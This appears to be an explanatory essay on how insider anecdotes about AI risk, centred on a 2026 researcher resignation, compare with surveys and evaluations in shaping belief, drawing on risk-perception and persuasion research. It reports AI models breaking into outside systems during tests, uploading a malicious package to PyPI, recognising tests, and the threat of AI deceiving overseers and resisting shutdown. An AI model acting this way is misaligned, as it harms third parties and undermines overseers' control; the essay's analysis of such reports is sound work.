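# How vivid insider anecdotes shape public and elite beliefs about AI risk

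## What counts as an insider anecdote, and which cases matter

People who build advanced artificial intelligence sometimes warn the public about it, and they tend to do so by telling stories about why they resigned, what colleagues admit in private, or something alarming that a model did in a test. People often assume that such stories change opinion more than surveys and test results do. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied parts of that assumption for decades, mostly in relation to other hazards, and the AI industry has recently produced a series of cases that could help test it. The largest so far came in September 2026.

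### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on the social platform X that he was resigning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic.

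Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reprints much of what Coxon wrote. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic were both acting irresponsibly and "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far outstrips people at nearly every task.) He wrote that the people building the technology believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed more fear in private. He explained that they kept building it for different reasons at each company. At OpenAI, many staff had not taken in what was at stake. At Anthropic they had, but they believed that no rival would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought a private company had no business launching such a gamble, and that preventing a global race might take measures as costly as a temporary ban on improving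 models.

Only a fairly small part of Coxon's account is first-hand. In the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that pressure to race would force the company to cut corners in the future. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two, and told CNN that current AI does not yet threaten civilization, according to Gonzales's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026). He also acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

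Coxon did know from experience how the staff of two leading labs talk, how quickly the models had improved, and some of how they behave. He told Axios that models now recognise when they are being tested, and called this "just a daily fact" of the work. The step from there to extinction is an argument that competition pushes companies to take risks, that AI that improves itself makes each risk larger, and that nobody yet knows how to control the result. A reader can weigh that argument without having worked in a lab. As an insider, Coxon added a report that the people building the models accept it themselves.

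Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed the former employee's report on X. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity.

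Hubinger is a very good witness to these beliefs, since some of them are his own, but his reply gave readers less help in judging whether they are correct. He called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported, and did not spell out how future systems might wipe people out. Axios urged members of Congress to pay attention to the warnings while describing them as "impossible to validate or appraise".

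### Insider, anecdote, systematic evidence

An insider here is someone who works or recently worked on building or testing advanced AI and speaks from that experience. Coxon and Hubinger clearly qualify. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, is a less clear case because of the word "recently". He was an insider when he left Google in 2023. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026), but by then he was speaking more as an eminent scientist than as someone who had just left a lab.

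An insider anecdote is an insider's account of a particular event, conversation or decision, offered as a reason to believe something about AI risk. Hubinger's figure of 10% doesn't count, because it is a judgement and doesn't describe an event. Coxon's remark that executives voice more fear in private than in public barely counts, because he named no executive and no occasion. In practice, anecdotes and judgements reach the public in the same post, so anyone who wants to know an anecdote's effect has to find a way to separate the two.

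Systematic evidence means findings gathered by a stated method over many cases, such as repeated tests of a model, surveys of experts, or records of incidents. A claim is not systematic just because it includes a number or many people support it. Marks's remark about seniority describes a pattern across a workforce, but he offered it as an impression, which a survey of staff by rank could check. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of AI development, but the letter does not show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign.

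The label "anecdote" describes how evidence came to light. An anecdote can be true, and a true one can matter a great deal. A message is vivid if it is concrete, emotional and easy to picture. Vividness is separate from how much the message proves, and a story can have plenty of either without the other.

### Three kinds of story and four earlier cases

Exit testimony is a person's account of why they left a job. The audience infers that things must be bad if someone gave up such a good job. The speaker is the best authority on their own motive, but the conditions behind it are harder for outsiders to see, and a person who leaves usually knows one team far better than the whole company.

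In reports of private talk, by contrast, the speaker relays somebody else's belief. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Outsiders cannot check such a remark unless the colleagues come forward. Some did, so this part of Coxon's account is unusually well supported.

Other insider anecdotes describe what a model did. Gonzales describes one from Anthropic's own tests, in which a setup mistake connected a cybersecurity exercise to the open internet. The model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Incidents like this usually leave logs, and researchers can sometimes put the model back in the same situation to see what it does, which they can't do with a conversation between colleagues.

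Real warnings mix the three. Coxon's thread contained exit testimony, reports of private talk, and a borrowed model story. He cited the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models, during internal tests, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He had already left OpenAI for Anthropic when the attack happened.

Four earlier cases come up again and again in comparisons:

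- Blake Lemoine, then at Google, published a conversation with the company's language model LaMDA in June 2022 and claimed that the model was sentient; Google put him on leave, as Ivakhiv (2022), in *Sentience, LaMDA-style*, recounts.
- Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.
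- Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase that gave Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, their headline.
- Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", as Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported.

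By the time of Sharma's letter, the form was familiar enough that Michal Podlewski, an observer quoted by PC Gamer, called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". But insiders' stories make quite different claims. Lemoine's claim was about sentience and had little to do with danger. His story was also about a model's behavior, and it relied on an edited transcript. Lemoine (2022) explained in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions into one and reworded some of their own prompts, though never the model's answers. Leike made a claim about his employer's priorities, which he was well placed to judge. Hinton made a forecast. Sharma's concerns went well beyond AI. The letter, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, described many "interconnected crises"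 happening at once. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading labs since 2023. That is a fair count of events, but they are not all evidence for the same claim.

### What they fear, and what else there is to go on

Most of these warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) groups the feared paths roughly into two. People could misuse AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, or a sufficiently autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Coxon's main concern, recursive self-improvement, makes the loss of control more likely. Once AI can do AI research, each generation helps build the next, and the cycle may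 move too fast for anyone to check what the systems are aiming at. If their aims have drifted from what people intended, the systems may be too capable to stop by the time anyone notices. Sceptics doubt the early steps of this argument. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, regards self-improvement as an old futurist trope that lets people skip the technical details.

Someone who would rather not take an insider's word for any of this has several places to look.

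Model evaluations are tests that researchers run on a model under set conditions, often many times over, as in Anthropic's review of its security incidents. After finding four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, Gonzales reports. How reassuring that is depends on how many of those transcripts gave a model the opportunity to do something similar. Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 incident and learned things that no one could have learned from the PyPI story alone. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to the model's behaviour. When the researchers told it outright that the internet was real, it mostly stood down and never repeated the original upload, though in 22% of the runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

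Expert surveys ask many researchers the same question. In the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, as Nolan notes. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. Nolan observes that this is close to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger was speaking of a single decade, and the survey question as she gives it has no deadline. The two survey answers are also inconsistent, because catastrophe through loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and so cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe overall. Answers that change this much with the wording are not firm estimates, even when hundreds of people give them. Surveys also go out of date quickly. Brookings cites a March 2025 report in which 76% of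 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence, but they answered before the advances of the following year and a half.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reported AI harms and near misses. One entry is *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The resignation is therefore a data point in a systematic record, and anyone who counts entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous will count some warnings along with the harms.

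The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also grades the companies. Its Summer 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, with a D+ for both on existential safety. The index used evidence only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack.

None of these sources measures the probability of human extinction, which has never happened and so has no observed rate. They provide only evidence about warning signs and experts' considered guesses. When comparing stories with systematic evidence, then, there is no settled number from systematic evidence on the largest question. People can also interpret the same number differently. Axios observes that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas most people hear it as they would a 10% chance of a plane crashing.

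### What "moves opinion more" could mean

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave the usual explanation of the Coxon episode, that "fear sells". That may be right, but it is hard to test as stated because it doesn't specify what effect fear has.

An insider anecdote can have four kinds of effect. The first is attention, meaning that people see the post, share it and search for the name. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and attention is the only effect on which nobody disputes his success. The second is belief, meaning a higher estimate of how likely or how bad an AI catastrophe would be. The third is priority, or how high people rank AI risk among the things they want dealt with, which political scientists call salience. The fourth is action, such as signing a petition, changing a vote or leaving a job. Among elites (here lawmakers, senior officials,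 company leaders and AI researchers), action might mean drafting a bill or calling a witness. The speaker of New York's city council called Coxon as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

One of these can easily happen without the others. Someone may read the whole thread and conclude that Coxon is exaggerating. Someone else may raise their estimate from 2% to 10% and still care more about the electricity bill. A lawmaker may act because constituents are frightened, without having changed any estimate. At the end of the thread, Coxon asked researchers in the labs to act on a belief that, if he and Marks are right, most of them already shared.

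The comparison also needs a baseline. A fair test would show similar groups of people either an insider's story or systematic evidence for the same claim, and measure each outcome separately. The events of September 2026 were nothing like this. The post came after a summer of widely reported break-ins by AI models, and Coxon himself attributed its reach mainly to timing.

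## How people judge a danger they cannot count

Neither Coxon nor most people who read Coxon's thread could calculate whether AI will kill everyone. People often judge dangers they cannot calculate, and psychologists began to study how they do it in the 1970s, during the argument over nuclear power. That argument resembled the present one about AI. Engineers quoted tiny probabilities from mathematical models, much of the public did not believe them, and there had been too few accidents to settle the question.

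### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In the psychometric paradigm, researchers have people rate many hazards on many scales, then look for the dimensions behind the ratings. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues introduced it in 1978 in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 83 Americans in 2013 and kept the wording almost unchanged, so their account in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) shows how the method works.

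Participants judged thirty activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some ranked the items by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The others did the same for benefits. Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales. Six measured how voluntarily people take on the risk, how soon death follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, and how new the risk is. The other three measured whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

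The researchers then averaged the ratings over all participants, which gave a table of thirty hazards by nine qualities. Many of the qualities rise and fall together. For example, a hazard that people rate as catastrophic usually gets high ratings for dread and deadliness too. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that finds such groups of qualities and replaces each group with a single score. Fischhoff and colleagues ended up with two scores, which they called dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk combined how catastrophic, deadly and instinctively feared a hazard seemed. Unknown risk combined how new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood it seemed. In later studies lack of control joined the dread group, so dread now usually covers how feared, uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly a hazard seems.

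Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) contains the best-known map of hazards, which plots 81 of them with dread on one axis and unknown risk on the other. Reactor accidents are in the corner where both are high, and bicycles are near the opposite corner. Handguns score high on dread although everyone understands how they kill. In the 1980s, microwave ovens seemed poorly understood, but hardly anyone dreaded them.

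Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements of risk followed yearly deaths much more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty items, while experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. Lay people who were asked to estimate yearly deaths gave figures roughly in line with the official ones, so the members' ranking was not simply a mistake about death tolls. The members meant something broader than deaths by "risk".

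Fox-Glassman and Weber found the ranking of the thirty items practically unchanged after almost four decades. In the 2013 study, nuclear power had an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50. Dread counted for more than it had in 1978. Researchers in Hungary and Norway found factors similar, though not identical, to the American ones, according to *Risk Perception in Poland*.

### What an accident signals

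In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, and experts expected few if any later cancers, but Slovic argued that no other accident in American history had been so costly to society. The accident ruined the utility's finances, brought stricter rules for the whole industry, led reactors around the world to run less and hardened public opposition to nuclear power. A train crash that kills dozens of people does not have comparable effects.

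Slovic explained the difference by signal value, his term for how far people take one event as a sign that more and worse events will follow. People already understand how trains crash, so they learn little from another crash. An accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that the people running it do not understand it. Signal value is therefore highest for hazards that rank high on both of the map's scales, dread and unknown risk.

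The summer 2026 break-ins by AI models fit this description, since they killed nobody and mattered mostly for what they might foreshadow. People can read the same signal in opposite ways. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein noted in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that Three Mile Island convinced some people that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while it gave others more faith in the reactor's safety systems. People could split the same way over the Claude model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Someone already worried sees a model that disregarded hints that its target was real, while someone less worried sees a company that found the incident, searched its records for others and published the result.

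### When people rate AI

Philipp Brauner and his colleagues at RWTH Aachen University applied the rating method to AI in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024). They asked 1,100 people, chosen to resemble the German population, to rate short scenarios about what AI will do within ten years. Each person saw a random 15 of the 71 scenarios, which ranged from "carries out medical diagnoses" to "destroys humanity". For each one, they rated how likely it was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall (its "value"), on scales from −100 to +100.

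On average, the respondents rated the scenarios slightly likely (+13), rather risky (+35), about neutral in benefit (−5) and somewhat negative in value (−20). The researchers then fitted an equation to estimate value from risk and benefit. A scenario that scored 10 points higher on risk, with the same benefit, scored about 5 points lower on value, and one that scored 10 points higher on benefit, with the same risk, scored about 7 points higher. These two ratings accounted for 96% of the differences in value between scenarios. For "destroys humanity", with an average risk of 42 and benefit of −29, the equation gives a value of about −41, and the respondents' actual average was −43. Value had almost no relation to how likely the respondents thought a scenario was.

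The figure of 42 is odd, because the same people gave a personal risk of 67 to AI supervising their private lives. Taken literally, these ratings mean that being watched is a greater danger to a person than the destruction of humanity, which would include that person. Respondents may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, or because they struggled to feel threatened by something they could not picture. The survey cannot separate these explanations, which matters because a vivid story could have a different effect in each case.

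Brauner and colleagues did not ask about the nine qualities in the 1978 study, so their results do not place AI on Slovic's map. Rating existential risk from AI on those scales by hand gives a fair idea of where it would fall. It would be involuntary, new, fatal and beyond any individual's control, it would kill everybody, and scientists disagree about how it would happen. Those ratings would put it at least as far into the corner as a reactor accident, while AI that corrects spelling would fall somewhere near bicycles.

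*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares the German public's answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, but they thought the worst scenarios were much less likely. They rated the likelihood that AI "destroys humanity" at −76, against the public's −20, and that it "can no longer be controlled by humans" at −24, against the public's +18. The widest gap in the other direction was over whether AI will be humorous, which the experts expected and the public did not.

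These experts are a different group from the insiders who issue warnings. They work in universities, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Each rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any given one. Their rating of −76 need not conflict with the typical 5% chance of extinction that machine-learning researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey. On a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", someone who believes the chance is 5% would naturally tick one of the two lowest points.

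Brauner, Glawe and colleagues' *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. The Chinese participants were much more positive about the scenarios (+20 on value, against −12). They gave risk and benefit about equal weight (−0.46 and +0.48), while the Germans gave more weight to benefit (−0.34 and +0.72). The researchers recruited participants through personal networks, and most were young and well educated. The difference in risk weights is weak evidence about culture, because the same kind of equation gave a risk weight of −0.49 in the large German survey. The two German samples differ more on risk than the small German sample and the Chinese one do. The smaller weight that the Chinese participants gave to benefit is harder to attribute to sampling, because both German samples gave it around 0.7.

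### One feeling behind two ratings

In all of these surveys, people tended to rate riskier scenarios as less useful. One might expect the opposite, since societies often accept dangerous technologies because they are useful. Ali Alhakami and Slovic found the same inverse relation for other technologies in 1994. They attributed it to people judging both risk and benefit from their general feeling about a technology, good or bad, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others tested this in 2000 by telling people about only one side of a technology, such as its benefits, and found that ratings of the other side often changed too.

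The correlation between a person's average risk rating and average benefit rating was −0.64 among the German public and −0.30 among the academic experts. This is consistent with people who know less about particular uses of AI relying more on an overall feeling about it. If so, a frightening story about a model that escaped from a test could also make a listener think less of AI in medicine.

### Averages and individuals

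Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, thought that the psychometric paradigm owed much of its success to averaging. Two neighbours may disagree completely about nuclear power, but averaging their ratings hides the disagreement, which lets the model's two factors explain more of the variation that remains. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg estimated that the model explained only around 20% of the variation in raw individual ratings. He also thought it somewhat circular to say that people find something risky because they dread it, since dread is already part of their reaction to the hazard.

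The AI surveys show the effect of averaging quite clearly, because Brauner and colleagues analysed the same answers in two ways. They compared the 71 scenarios by averaging over people, and compared people by averaging over the scenarios each had rated.

| Who rated | What the analysis compares | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Variation in value explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German public | 71 scenarios | −0.50 | +0.71 | 96% |
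| Academic AI experts | 71 scenarios | −0.48 | +0.80 | 92% |
| German public | 1,100 people | −0.36 | +0.70 | 82% |
| Academic AI experts | 119 people | −0.20 | +0.62 | 55% |

The finding that experts discount risk is clear when the analysis compares people but nearly disappears when it compares scenarios. Even the lower rows use each person's average over 15 answers, so the raw answers would presumably fit worse.

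Defenders of the paradigm reply that its founders wanted to know why nuclear power frightens people more than bicycles do. Because that question is about hazards, averaging over people is the right way to answer it. Researchers can also analyse individual ratings alongside the averages, as Willis, DeKay and colleagues did for environmental hazards in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (2005). Their averages produced six factors, which suggests that the number of dimensions depends partly on which hazards and scales researchers choose.

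The reply works for the founders' question. Sjöberg's point still matters for insider stories, because people react to a story individually. The map gives reason to expect strong reactions to stories about AI catastrophe in general, but it helps very little in predicting which readers will react.

### What comes easily to mind

People who have no figures often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is the availability heuristic, and it usually works because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when examples are easy to remember for other reasons, as after a recent disaster or a frightening film.

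*Facts vs. Fears*, by Slovic and his co-authors, describes how students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated yearly American deaths from 41 causes. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and they tended to overestimate dramatic causes. They judged that accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many. They thought homicide was about as deadly as stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many people. The researchers found similar distortions in two newspapers, which printed three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease. They didn't conclude that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may also print what readers already care about.

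Discussing a remote danger can make it seem more likely, whatever the purpose of the discussion. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about buried nuclear waste by explaining why each possible leak is improbable. The audience may leave thinking that they had no idea so many things could go wrong. An availability cascade occurs when repeating a claim makes it seem more true, which leads people to repeat it more.

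A close parallel to the AI warnings is the debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In the 1970s, leading researchers in the field publicly raised the possibility that newly made organisms might escape and cause harm. People praised them at first, but as the debate heated up, in the words of one account, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists soon regretted having spoken. The scenarios they had raised were taken more seriously than their evidence justified. The hazards of AI are different, so this case doesn't show whether AI researchers are wrong.

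Availability can also make people too calm. The geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains assumed the worst flood they remembered was roughly the worst possible, and he blamed their inability to imagine floods that had never occurred. Nobody has a memory of an AI catastrophe. Professionals have the same weakness. When researchers showed car mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with several major ones left out, the mechanics were almost as bad as lay people at noticing how much was missing.

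### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less probable, since every added detail must also be true. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often miss this. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983, and the average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The break in relations seemed more plausible to the forecasters when the invasion gave a reason for it.

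For example, using invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that within ten years an AI model breaks out of a test and keeps running where its developers can't reach it. If that happens, there is a 25% chance that it gathers enough resources to resist being shut down, and if it does, a 10% chance that the result is human extinction. The probability of the whole story is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%. If all the other routes to extinction by AI add another 1.5%, the total is 2%.

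A reader might put the chance of extinction by AI at 2% when asked about it in general, then hear an insider tell the escape story in detail and put the chance of that story at 5%. These answers contradict each other, because the story is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The typical answers in the AI Impacts survey contradicted each other in the same way.

The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. The first may have been too low because the reader had never thought of a model escaping. In the car study, lay people who saw the full diagram put 8% of failures down to "other" problems. Those who saw a version without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief should have put 47% there, but their figure was only double the first group's. So a detailed story can mislead people about its own probability and also remind them of a route they had left out. A careful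 reader would raise the general estimate if the route was new to them, then multiply the probabilities of the story's steps.

People often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, but they make this mistake less often when they can count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second a higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. This remedy is hard to apply to extinction, because there are no hundred cases to imagine counting.

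### What a story would add

Existential risk from AI therefore has most of the qualities that make people dread a hazard, but it has no casualty figures and, if the German ratings are a guide, people feel little personal danger from it. A vivid insider story gives them a picture of a catastrophe. This research suggests that the story would raise listeners' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, particularly if they couldn't picture one before, and would make some of them view AI in general less favorably.

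Different kinds of insider story probably also work differently. Coxon's report that colleagues talk of "crunch time for humanity" expresses strong feeling but gives almost no concrete detail. The PyPI incident has a place, a sequence of events and 15 affected systems, so it should be easier to recall. A resignation could still have high signal value, because it suggests that the people closest to the system do not trust those in charge of it.

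These predictions come from studies in which people rated hazards, and none of those studies gave people an insider's story to read. Testing them requires experiments that compare the effects of stories and statistics. If the predictions hold, reassuring systematic evidence is at a particular disadvantage, because Anthropic's four break-ins are easier to picture than hundreds of millions of uneventful transcripts.

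## Stories against statistics: persuasion and memory

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that give some people a single case and others a summary of many cases, then compare what the two groups think or do. In the early experiments, a single case seemed to influence people very strongly. Later results were much more mixed, partly because researchers measured different outcomes and partly because most of them asked for opinions only once, straight away.

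### One case against many

In 1977, Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett reported an experiment with University of Michigan students who planned to major in psychology and were choosing courses. Some students saw average ratings from almost everyone who had taken each course. Others heard a handful of older students rate each course and say a sentence or two about it. The comments changed the students' choices far more than the averages did.

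That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a comment can explain why a course is bad, which an average can't. This justification is weaker when people know that a case is unusual, a situation Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett tested in 1980. Participants read a colourful account of a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. The researchers told some of them that she was typical of people on welfare and others that she was very unusual. Both groups had harsher views of welfare recipients in general than people who had not read the account, and the warning made little difference. The researchers got much the same result with a filmed interview with a prison guard, who came across as humane in one version and callous in the other.

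Of all the laboratory findings, Hamill and colleagues' comes closest to the usual worry about insider anecdotes. Readers of Coxon's thread had even less protection than Hamill's participants, because nobody had surveyed lab staff and could tell them how typical Coxon was. The experiments mainly showed that people generalise too readily from one case. They did not show that people learn less from a good statistic than from a story, because no participant got a statistic in place of the story.

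### The vividness effect

Nisbett thought that single cases had this power because they were vivid. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson checked this idea in their 1982 review, *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*. Most of the experiments they collected compared a dull version of a message with a lively one that used concrete wording, added photographs, or replaced text with video. The lively version usually persuaded people no more than the dull one.

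In Taylor and Thompson's review, case histories tended to have more influence than statistics. Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the cause, because people often make poor use of statistics even when nothing vivid is presented alongside them. This finding may be why *Involved but Inaccurate*, by Freling, Saini and Yang, cites the review as evidence that anecdotes are more influential.

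Taylor and Thompson also suggested that vividness might matter mainly when messages compete for attention. Participants in a typical experiment read whatever the researcher gives them, whereas posts on X constantly compete to be read. Far more people saw Coxon's post than will ever look up a survey of machine-learning researchers. Laboratory comparisons therefore measure only what happens once someone is reading, and miss a story's clearest advantage, which is attracting attention.

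### Pooling the experiments

In 1997, Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss published an early meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of statistics and stories. It averaged the results of about 15 experiments that measured how far people came to agree with a message. Statistics were slightly more persuasive, with an average correlation of about 0.10. If one randomly chosen person read the statistics and another read the story, the one who read the statistics would be more persuaded about 56% of the time.

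In 2015, Simon Zebregs and colleagues used 15 studies of health messages to compare the effects of statistics and personal stories. Statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, such as whether people thought a disease was dangerous, while stories had more effect on intentions, such as whether people planned to get vaccinated. Zebregs and colleagues thought this was because statistics appeal more to reasoning, which shapes beliefs and attitudes more, and stories appeal more to feeling, which shapes intentions more.

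If the findings from health research hold for AI, the common assumption that insider stories persuade better than statistics is wrong about beliefs but right about intentions to act. Applying those findings to AI is a big leap, though, because a health campaign usually asks people to do something definite for their own benefit, such as booking an appointment. Few people who read a warning about extinction could name anything comparable to do.

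Freling, Saini, Yang and two others published a larger meta-analysis of 61 papers in 2020. They found that statistics were more persuasive when emotional engagement was low, and anecdotes were more persuasive when it was high, such as when the message concerned a severe threat, the audience's health or a decision about themselves. This would explain why earlier reviewers disagreed, since a review's average result depends on how many of its experiments were about frightening subjects.

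In *Involved but Inaccurate*, Freling and colleagues asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. One policy had better customer satisfaction ratings, while a work colleague's experience favoured the other. People relied more on the ratings when the stakes were higher, except when the researchers raised the stakes by making them feel vulnerable. Then they relied more on the colleague's story. A second experiment suggested that emotional engagement was the reason. In two more, feeling vulnerable pushed people towards anecdotes more strongly if they tended to judge things in context than if they took problems apart piece by piece.

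### Which side of the line extinction falls on

Anecdotes may not have the advantage over statistics on human extinction that they have on other severe, personal threats. In the 2020 meta-analysis, that advantage depended on how engaged people felt, and the low ratings of personal risk in the German survey by Brauner and colleagues suggest that many don't feel engaged.

In *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials depends…* (2024), Marina Wieluch and Sandra Praxmarer-Carus tested whether psychological distance affects how well statistics and personal stories persuade. Psychological distance covers whether a danger threatens oneself or strangers, today or years from now. People tend to think about distant things in general terms and close things in concrete detail, so the researchers predicted that statistics would suit distant issues and personal stories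 would suit close ones. Their three experiments supported this. People also rated evidence that matched the distance as more useful to them personally.

Earlier tests had gone less well. One team found no difference between stories and statistics at any distance. Another found that distance mattered in the predicted direction, but could not show both that stories were more persuasive about near events and that statistics were more persuasive about distant ones. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus argue that such a result is enough to support the theory, because distance is relative. This seems a fair defence, but it makes the theory hard to apply to AI. The theory would then predict that statistics are more persuasive about a remote catastrophe than about a nearby one, but not whether they are more persuasive than stories.

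Most of the public probably starts with low engagement, when statistics persuade slightly better than stories. An insider's warning may then engage people enough for stories to become more persuasive. Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, places a vague future danger only a few years away. Someone who was already frightened would have been more open to a story from the start.

AI extinction warnings also differ from health messages in the testimony and statistics available. A smoker who describes having lung cancer has suffered the harm and is much like the people the campaign wants to reach. Nobody can give that kind of testimony about extinction, though an insider can describe fearing it or an incident that might foreshadow it. A cancer rate is calculated from actual cases, while a survey of AI researchers averages their guesses. In most experiments in the meta-analyses, there was good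 reason to treat the statistic as the better evidence, and that reason is weaker for extinction.

### One victim or millions

People who think stories move others to act often cite the identifiable victim effect, the finding that people give more to help one named person than to help a large group. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people five dollars for filling in a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14. A third group read about Rokia and saw the statistics, and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to her story seemed to make people less generous.

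Maximilian Maier and colleagues tried to replicate the identifiable victim effect in 2023 with about a thousand people and found no sign of it. One failed replication isn't conclusive, but a 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had already found a tiny average effect, a correlation of about 0.05 across 41 studies. The effect showed up mainly under particular conditions, such as when the victim was a single child in a photograph.

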